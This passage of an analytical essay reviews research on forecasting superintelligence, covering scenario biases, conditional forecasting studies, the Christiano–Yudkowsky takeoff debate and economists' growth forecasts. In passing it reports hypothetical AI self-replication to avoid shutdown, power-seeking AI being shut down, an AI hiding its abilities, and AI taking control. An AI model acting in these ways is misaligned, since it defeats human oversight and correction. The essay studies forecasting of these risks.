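Imagining many outcomes in detail causes a different problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' predictions, reported an example in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists judged the possible futures of Canada and of Japan, then worked through scenarios that divided those futures into more specific ones. Afterwards, their probabilities for outcomes of which only one could happen added up to more than 1. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas foxes and those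 who rely on one big idea hedgehogs. The foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates more in these exercises because they could see how almost anything might happen.

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) studied this effect with simpler questions. One group of people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

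Suppose that after reading several scenarios, someone gives 60% to superintelligence by 2030, 50% to a later arrival and 30% to never, for a total of 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 gives 43%, 36% and 21%, which add up to 100%. But this assumes that reading the scenarios inflated all three figures in the same proportion, and someone who has read mostly fast scenarios has probably inflated the first figure most.

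### Scenarios can also reveal overlooked paths

Defenders of scenarios reply that people neglect possibilities nobody has mentioned. The best experiment in their favour is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), in which people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including the ignition and the starting system. To account for the missing causes, this group should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

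This is the same effect as in the study of causes of death. Naming a possibility makes people give it more weight, which improves their estimate if they had forgotten that possibility and makes it worse if they had already allowed for it. Reading *AI 2027* probably should have changed the mind of a forecaster who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research. But a forecaster who had already thought about this for years probably shouldn't have given superintelligence a higher probability just because the story was vivid.

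Scenarios can also reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. But the benefit comes from considering several futures, so a reader of a single story with dated events may not get it.

None of these experiments shows that scenarios make forecasts of real events more accurate. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of prediction methods for diplomats, found robust evidence for human forecasting and quantitative models, but little for foresight methods, which include scenarios. The reviewer saw this as a reason for caution rather than rejection, because people who use these methods have shown little interest in testing them. It therefore seems reasonable to find possibilities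 with a scenario and estimate their probabilities separately.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues ranked early signs by value of information. They first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023, for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that would change their estimates of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They usually named events at three successive dates, and each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if their idea led to one of the most valuable questions.

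The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about one minute judging each question, and the team used these and other ratings to choose a short list. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. They were sceptics, whose average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.25%. Eleven experts, whose average was 16.8%, answered some of the questions, with four to six experts on each.

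The table gives some of the results, with scores as percentages of the maximum value of information.

| Event | By | Chance, superforecasters | Score, superforecasters | Score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs ("administrative disempowerment") | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
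| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably does what people want) | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 39% | 0.26% | 0.37% |
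| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI makes a large share of companies' purchases on its own | 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 0.98% |

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, including the one about machines matching human intelligence. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

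But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the popular questions. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter designed to find informative ones, which relied partly on ratings from the same eight people, while the other questions only had to be popular. The result supports interviewing experts, writing many questions and discarding most of them, but it doesn't show that an expert's average idea is nine times as informative as a question on a public site.

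One respondent accounts for most of the 3.55% for administrative disempowerment. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of their estimated extinction risk therefore came from cases where the event happens, and the question scored 25% for them. The other seven respondents must have averaged about 0.5%, which is lower than the average for revenue. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an outlier among eight people might represent a real minority view in a larger group. They also warned that no difference between individual questions was statistically significant, so the order in the table could easily change in a larger study.

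For the superforecasters, revenue ranked third among all the signs and first among the economic ones, but the condition was easier to meet than it may seem. It required revenue to double every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year, while the compute forecast for *AI 2027* had the leading company's revenue roughly tripling each year. Figures from any one of four market research firms were also enough for a yes, so the firm reporting the fastest growth would decide the answer. On average, the superforecasters said that a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction by 2.5, against 1.2 for the experts. Neither group was asked about growth as fast as in *AI 2027*, which might have raised their estimates more.

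Other economic and political signs scored poorly. The arms race question, which required heavy government spending in both the United States and China or very high private investment with no dominant company, barely changed either group's forecasts. Among the popular questions, restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%, and American public opinion about the risk of extinction from AI scored 0.12%. All of these resemble steps in *AI 2027*.

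The experts also found early signs much less informative than later ones. Their average score was 0.63% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). People who took the risk of extinction seriously therefore expected to learn little about it this decade, at least from these questions.

Stories may have affected the judges in this study too. In a follow-up, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of four warning signs. The survey required the probabilities of the combinations to add up to 100%, which rules out the error that Tetlock found. Even so, the group's estimate of extinction rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94%. Two people accounted for the change, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether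 these two had changed their minds because of AI news in the intervening months or because they had thought through the combinations.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the conditional trees study, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

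The estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse that humanity can't recover from) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their estimates changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

The two groups searched for cruxes, events due by 2030 that would most change their beliefs. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by 1.2 points, or about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, and progress in many of its abilities, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

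This is consistent with the high rank of revenue in the conditional trees study because the two results measure different things. An event is informative to a forecaster if it would change that person's estimate, and it is a crux if it would bring two people's estimates closer together. A large difference in participants can't explain the results, since the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies and the team recruited the experts from the collaboration's list of candidates.

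The group averages for revenue illustrate the difference. If revenue doubled every two years, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.25% to about 0.6%, and the experts' from 16.8% to about 20%, so the gap between them would grow from about 17 percentage points to about 20. If revenue grew more slowly, the gap would shrink only to about 16. The superforecasters also thought the faster growth was more likely (33%, against 17% for the experts), so expectations about revenue don't explain why the experts were more worried.

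Economic indicators were weak in absolute terms in both studies. Revenue ranked third with 1.68%, and AI making purchases on its own scored almost nothing among the superforecasters. The findings therefore conflict little. Revenue growth would make sceptics slightly more worried, but it would resolve little of their disagreement with people who are already worried.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after AI becomes powerful. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The result was similar in the conditional trees, where the superforecasters gave machines an even chance of matching human intelligence before 2040 but said, on average, that this would not change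 their estimate of the risk of extinction.

Neither study used the arrival of superintelligence as its final question, so their rankings may not carry over to forecasts like *AI 2027*. Revenue could be a useful sign of how soon superintelligence will arrive even if it is a weak predictor of whether people will survive it. A high score for AI killing a million people doesn't mean such a disaster would bring superintelligence closer.

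Small changes in a question's wording can also reverse whether an event raises or lowers a forecast. The experts in the conditional trees study said that administrative disempowerment would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this odd, because a frightening incident might lead governments to take the danger more seriously. The researchers replied that the worried group in the collaboration had lowered its estimate when the question was about AI causing many deaths or a lot of damage. They suggested that the different wording or the very small number of experts might explain the discrepancy. A government crackdown or a public scare would be ambiguous in the same way.

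### Forecasts conditional on test results

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that examined something closer to the mechanism in *AI 2027*. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. They then gave a new estimate for each of various hypothetical test results.

The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines spending on computing power with better algorithms. If a company uses twice as much computing power, and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. The forecasters predicted whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

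Without any condition, the experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. On the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The condition removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. In the terms of the previous section, their move from 8% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' ratio was close to 1.

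Both groups agreed that they would learn little if AI beat human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. Long research projects were more informative, perhaps because they require more planning and originality, though METR notes that they may differ from RE-Bench in other ways.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything a person can. The superforecasters were split on this, and many expected physical limits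 and human intervention to prevent extreme effects.

This suggests treating faster AI research and a transformed world as separate steps when testing a scenario. A test result might persuade both groups that AI can accelerate research, yet they could still disagree just as much about the economy. METR calls the numbers only suggestive, because the samples were small and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

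### Turning a scenario into a cluster of questions

Most of these studies ranked signs one at a time. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed joining scenario planning to forecasting through question clusters, which are groups of short-term questions whose answers together indicate which of several scenarios is unfolding. Scenarios help people ask important questions but are worded too vaguely to score, while the questions in forecasting tournaments are clear but often too narrow to interest decision-makers.

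*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of a "4th Industrial Revolution", in which AI greatly disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. Experts chose three early signs of it in 2015. Each sign had to correlate strongly with the final outcome but weakly with the other signs, so that the forecaster wouldn't count the same evidence twice.

A conditional tree is more demanding because it puts the signs in order and gives a probability for each branch. To compare trees, Karger and colleagues suggested an evidence ratio. A panel of forecasters estimates the probability of a later event X, once assuming that a sign A appears and once assuming that it doesn't:

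evidence ratio = |mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much the forecasters disagree within each branch, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one example tree, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% otherwise. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points in both branches, the ratio is about 3.5. If it is 35 points, the ratio is only about 1, because the forecasters' disagreement is as large as the difference between the branches. A high ratio therefore requires the forecasters to agree, but they could still all be wrong.

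Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a version of the cluster method at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They wrote three scenarios for 2025. In one, the AI industry booms while tensions between the United States and China grow. In another it booms as tensions ease, and in the last it declines as tensions grow. Then they turned each scenario into measurable questions in several steps:

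1. List the trends that would lead to the scenario, such as growing tensions between the two countries.
2. Choose measures for each trend. For tensions, they used trade, visas for Chinese workers, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.
3. Project each measure forward from past data, and ask a crowd of forecasters to predict it as well.
4. Subtract the projection from the crowd's forecast and divide by the width of the projection's confidence interval. The result, called the trend departure, shows how surprising the crowd's forecast is given the past.
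5. Average the trend departures for each trend.

The crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 0.9. The other three measures of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was about 0.6. When Page and colleagues gave trade half the weight and the flights a tenth, the average rose to 0.8. The change is modest, but it shows that the result depends partly on the choice of weights.

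The forecasts favoured the two scenarios with growing tensions but didn't clearly distinguish between them, because the measures of commercial investment in AI departed only slightly from their past trends. Rapid revenue growth is a similarly weak indicator for *AI 2027*, since it barely distinguishes an early superintelligence from a later one.

The largest trend departure by far was 5.2, for remote jobs in software engineering. Page and colleagues had chosen this measure as a sign of the scenario with a booming industry and easing tensions. But by October 2020 it had risen sharply because the pandemic had moved office work online, which had little to do with that scenario.

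The big advantage of clusters over the expert rankings is that people can soon check the forecasts. In March 2021 CSET reported that, in early results, its crowd had outperformed projections from historical data. This is evidence that a crowd can predict measures such as trade. A separate test is needed to find out whether those measures indicate which scenario is coming.

### What people say would change their minds

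The scores for conditional trees, the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration and the conditional forecasts in the METR pilot are all based on how people expect future events to change their beliefs. They could be a poor guide to choosing indicators if people don't change their minds as they predicted, or if they do but are wrong about what the events mean.

People often find it hard to give conditional forecasts. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, many of the forecasters, who were among the best available, at first gave numbers implying that an early sign and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy. Revising the answers removed the inconsistency but did not necessarily make them accurate.

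It is also hard to guess what would persuade other people. When McCaslin's team made its short list, five colleagues who knew the experts' views well tried to pick the questions the experts would find informative. For questions due by 2030, their ratings correlated negatively with the experts' ratings. The experts' second-highest-rated question, about AI making purchases, was one the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. Scenario writers who want indicators that will convince sceptics should probably ask some sceptics first.

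McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again when the first questions resolve in 2030. If deep learning revenue has doubled every two years by then, the researchers can check whether the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk have risen by a factor of about 2.5. That would test whether people update as they said they would, but not whether revenue growth makes extinction or superintelligence more likely.

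That second test needs cases in which both the sign and the outcome are known, and there are none for superintelligence. Karger and colleagues admit that nobody knows how quickly the link between a short-term sign and a distant outcome fades. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years. Tetlock and others found that experts could still beat simple historical averages on certain political questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than over short periods. Those questions were about slow-moving matters with many earlier cases, such as borders and nuclear proliferation.

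## Whether economic change must come before superintelligence: theory and expert forecasts

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI research will go can still disagree about whether the economy will change before superintelligence arrives. If the economy has to change first, a year of ordinary growth is good evidence that superintelligence is some way off, but otherwise it is almost no evidence.

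### The case for a gradual takeoff

The best-known argument that the economy will change first comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A takeoff is the period in which AI's influence on the world goes from modest to overwhelming. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing by roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

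Christiano's argument has five premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier.
2. The slightly worse AI will be nearly as useful, so it will raise growth nearly as much.
3. Investors will pay for it. If someone can raise money for an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits in between.
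4. Businesses will adopt it in time. They are slow to adopt today's AI and would be quick to adopt a very powerful one, so they should adopt the AI in between at a speed in between.
5. Before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, so self-improvement will also start slowly.

Christiano also appeals to history. British output rose fairly smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs and ships improved gradually too. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception, and he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

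Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second and fourth, which could be false because a slightly worse AI might earn very little, or might be useful but take ten years to spread.

Even a gradual takeoff would be quick by ordinary standards. In a discussion under the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, one participant expected the economic value of AI to more than triple each year. The table uses an invented starting value to show what happens if AI's economic value exactly triples each year while the rest of the economy stays fixed at 100.

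| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before year 6, and any ordinary growth in the rest of the economy would complete the doubling, so this counts as a gradual takeoff. But economists could easily attribute the extra growth in the first two years to other causes. That becomes hard only in year 3, and three years later output is doubling annually.

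### Why output might not move first

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the second premise. He thinks something with 95% of the ingredients of a powerful technology often has almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains much like ours but have not developed space travel. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, but keeps growing if it causes slightly more.

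Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for inventing things, whereas AI companies will select their systems for usefulness and will therefore find any large, easy improvement early. This weakens the analogy considerably. Yudkowsky answered that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain did produce a general intelligence, so such jumps are at least possible. That seems right, but it doesn't show how likely companies are to find one.

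Yudkowsky's objections to the fourth premise are more practical. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, and he has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy such a car. An AI with goals of its own might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In either case, economic growth would look normal until very late.

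In an earlier essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes a broader claim about warning signs. He expects the signs of advanced AI to resemble smoke under a door, which people can always argue about. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

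Expert forecasts may not settle the argument. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, but he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that because people say it in both situations, the statement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

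The essay is about whether people will agree on what a sign means, not whether the sign is diagnostic. But it still conflicts with Christiano's view. If world output doubled in four years, very few people would keep arguing that nothing unusual was happening.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against economic measures in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, which he wrote before *AI 2027*. He criticized, among others, researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Kokotajlo cares more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but perhaps from different capabilities and after different delays. Raising world output requires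 companies all over the world to adopt AI, but an AI could take control just by overcoming whoever opposes it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift before output does. He is right to warn against relying too heavily on it, because the conquests took about two centuries, while the dispute about AI is over the order of events within a few years.

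Christiano disagreed, telling Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. The two positions are slightly closer than they look, because the point of no return could come well before superintelligence. People might lose control first, then see growth accelerate, and then see superintelligence.

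### AI that stays inside the laboratory

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so AI improves a great deal without raising economic output. Output rises only when the company sells a product and its customers reorganise their work around it.

National accounts would mostly miss the progress before then. Statisticians generally value the software and research that a company makes for its own use at production cost, mainly wages and equipment. If the same staff and chips achieve 25 times as much, measured output hardly changes.

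Sales would not show up clearly in GDP either. In Dean's projections, the leading company triples its revenue in 2027, adding $95 billion. That is roughly 0.3% of an American economy of about $30 trillion, and the effect on GDP would be smaller than many routine revisions to the figures.

This route does leave some traces in economic data, because data centres count as investment when companies build them. A company that needs far more computing power will therefore raise output before it sells anything. It also gives up revenue by keeping the model to itself, and Christiano's third premise implies that companies will release capable models early to make a profit. Whether they do depends on how much they value a few months' lead in research compared with sales. A company that expects superintelligence within the year might give up a great deal of revenue for that lead.

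### What flat growth would mean to each side

Suppose two forecasters both give superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. One thinks a gradual takeoff is twice as likely as an abrupt one, and the other thinks the reverse. By the end of 2028, economic output has not accelerated. Assume the probability of seeing no acceleration by then was 10% if superintelligence was coming by 2030 through a gradual takeoff, and 100% otherwise.

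For the first forecaster, the flat figures reduce the probability of "soon and gradual" from 0.2 to 0.02 before rescaling, while "soon and abrupt" stays at 0.1 and "later or never" stays at 0.7. The probability of superintelligence by 2030 therefore falls from 30% to 0.12/0.82, or 15%. The second forecaster starts with 0.1 for "soon and gradual" and 0.2 for "soon and abrupt", so the same figures reduce the probability only from 30% to 0.21/0.91, or 23%.

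The first forecaster now also has to put an 83% chance (0.10/0.12) on superintelligence coming abruptly if it comes by 2030. Someone who believes in gradual takeoffs can reasonably treat flat growth as a reason to expect superintelligence later, but can't also count on years of economic warning if it comes soon.

### The mathematics olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled early enough to matter. The obvious candidate was whether economic output would double in four years before it doubled in one. This was nearly useless as a bet because Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world was close. Christiano offered terms anyway, but found it unsatisfying that nobody would be paid until just before the end.

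Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability of a gold at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

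Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, so an observer who had trusted the two equally might then give his view twice as much weight as Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3.

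In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. He had already explained why such a result would settle little. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there was compatible with smooth progress in crowded fields. The subject also had little economic importance and hardly any earlier trend to break. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

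One reader commented at the time that most people in deep learning would probably have given a probability above 16%. If so, the result is better evidence about who understood mathematical AI than about takeoff. A gradual takeoff is compatible with a gold medal in 2025 or in 2035, and neither man's view of the world economy implied a date for the medal. Christiano's planned move from 30% to 50% on fast takeoff therefore looks too large, although he was right to expect advanced AI sooner.

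### What growth models predict

Economists have tried to work out what the approach to very fast growth would look like. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, imagined a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs that an economy is approaching it:

| Sign | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Otherwise, scarce workers hold back output however good the machines are |
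| Productivity growth rises | Better machines make the whole economy more efficient |
| Capital's share of income rises | Owners of machines earn what workers used to earn |
| The ratio of capital to output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate | Firms accumulate machines faster than output grows |
| Information capital's share rises | Computers and software become the most useful kind of capital |
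| More productivity growth is missing from the standard accounts | Official figures miss many of the gains from information technology |

When Nordhaus applied the tests, he concluded that the singularity was not near. (The next section covers more recent readings.)

The first sign matters most because it determines what several of the others should do. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily firms replace one input with another as relative prices change. A standard formula for output is:

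Y = [a(AK)^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is capital, A is how effective each unit of capital is, and L is labour. Suppose that AK and L both start at 1 and that a is one third, so capital earns a third of income. Suppose AI then makes capital a thousand times as effective while the number of workers stays the same.

If σ is 1.25, output rises about 31-fold and capital's share of income rises from a third to two-thirds. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only 50% and capital's share falls to almost nothing. In the second case, machines are so abundant that they are cheap, and nearly all income goes to workers because every product still needs some of their labour. Capital's share could therefore fall even as AI improves hugely, if human labour still limits output.

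Nordhaus used 1.25 in an illustrative simulation. Robin Hanson reported in *Failed Singularity Model* that the simulation held labour constant and made capital 10% more effective each year. Growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation never changed, because capital made up a growing share of the economy.

Theorists disagree more openly about the ratio of capital to output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) adopts three of Nordhaus's signs but omits this one because its direction is ambiguous. The ratio may rise at first if companies build up certain kinds of capital, such as data centres, before automation raises output much. It falls once machines do most of the work and keep improving, because each unit of capital then produces more. An observer could therefore take a falling ratio as evidence either that the singularity is far away or that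 it has begun.

Philip Trammell, an economist on the lab's team, is working with Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones on which trends to expect at the start of such a transition. One measure they have added is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making machines without human labour. This seems a more specific sign than GDP growth, since a consumer boom could not produce it.

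Growth economists disagree mainly about how much of the economy AI can automate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the range of views. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, and growth can become faster than exponential. In a later model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Acemoglu, who expects companies to automate few valuable tasks profitably in the near term, calculated that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

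Much of this gap comes from bottlenecks. The formula above applies to tasks as well as to capital and labour. With σ at 0.5, if AI performed tasks that account for 30% of spending at no cost, output would rise by at most 43% (1/0.7 − 1). At 90% of spending, output could reach ten times its original level, and at 100% there would be no limit. An economy could therefore automate many tasks with modest effects, then change enormously when the last ones are automated. This gives Yudkowsky's conclusion some support from ordinary economics, although he reached it by a different argument.

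Research might be one of the hard tasks. According to a report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, income per person grew at a constant rate for 80 years while the number of researchers grew exponentially, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Models that include this effect predict that economic growth will slow as population growth slows. Both explosive growth driven by AI and stagnation are plausible, according to the report.

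Even people who accept full automation disagree about whether explosive growth would follow. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, one participant gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and the other gave it 10% to 20%. The sceptic pointed out that ten years of 20% growth would fit about 90 years of progress at the twentieth century's rate into a decade.

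### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants took about eight hours on average. They first forecast the American economy all things considered, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

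In the rapid scenario, AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform every freelance programmer, and run robots in any home or factory. The scenario requires AI to do this work as cheaply and reliably as humans, but does not require businesses to have adopted it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6%, and the public 18.1%.

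The table shows each group's median forecasts. The growth figures are annual averages over five years, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth 2025–2029 | The same, if rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | The same, if rapid | 80% interval for 2045–2049, if rapid | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
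| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation was 62.6% in early 2025, and economists expect it to fall to 58.3% by 2050 even without assuming rapid AI progress, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI.

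Christiano's four-year doubling needs growth of 19% a year, which is far above all of these medians and above the 7% at the top of the economists' interval for the late 2040s. The comparison is imperfect, because he was writing about world output and they were forecasting US output. But if the economists are right, output won't give much warning of superintelligence. Yudkowsky also expects little warning, but he thinks AI will become overwhelming before it has time to affect the economy, while the economists expect even very capable AI to affect it slowly.

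The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the survey, describes the economists' reasons. The most common was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought a large fall in the number of people working would itself reduce output. Among the respondents with the highest growth forecasts, a few doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in the economy they forecast.

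Comparing AI with electricity is reasonable if AI is a tool that people have to learn to use. The comparison is less convincing in the rapid scenario, where AI can manage a business and robots can work in any factory, because such systems could do much of the reorganising themselves. By the 2040s, machines that do research in days would also have had 15 or 20 years to make further progress. A forecast of 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with that unless something other than intelligence holds the economy back.

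The sample may also be unrepresentative. The team invited 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists who took part came from its list of especially prominent ones. These participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and region, which made little difference, but reweighting can't show how the people who declined would have answered.

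The economists disagreed far more among themselves than the groups disagreed with each other. Disagreement about the long run was mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Forecasters in METR's pilot showed the same pattern.

These forecasts also show that one growth figure could tell us little. Economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 is 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual distributions, the middle 80% ran from 0.73% to 4.56% overall and from 1.21% to 6.42% in the rapid scenario, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

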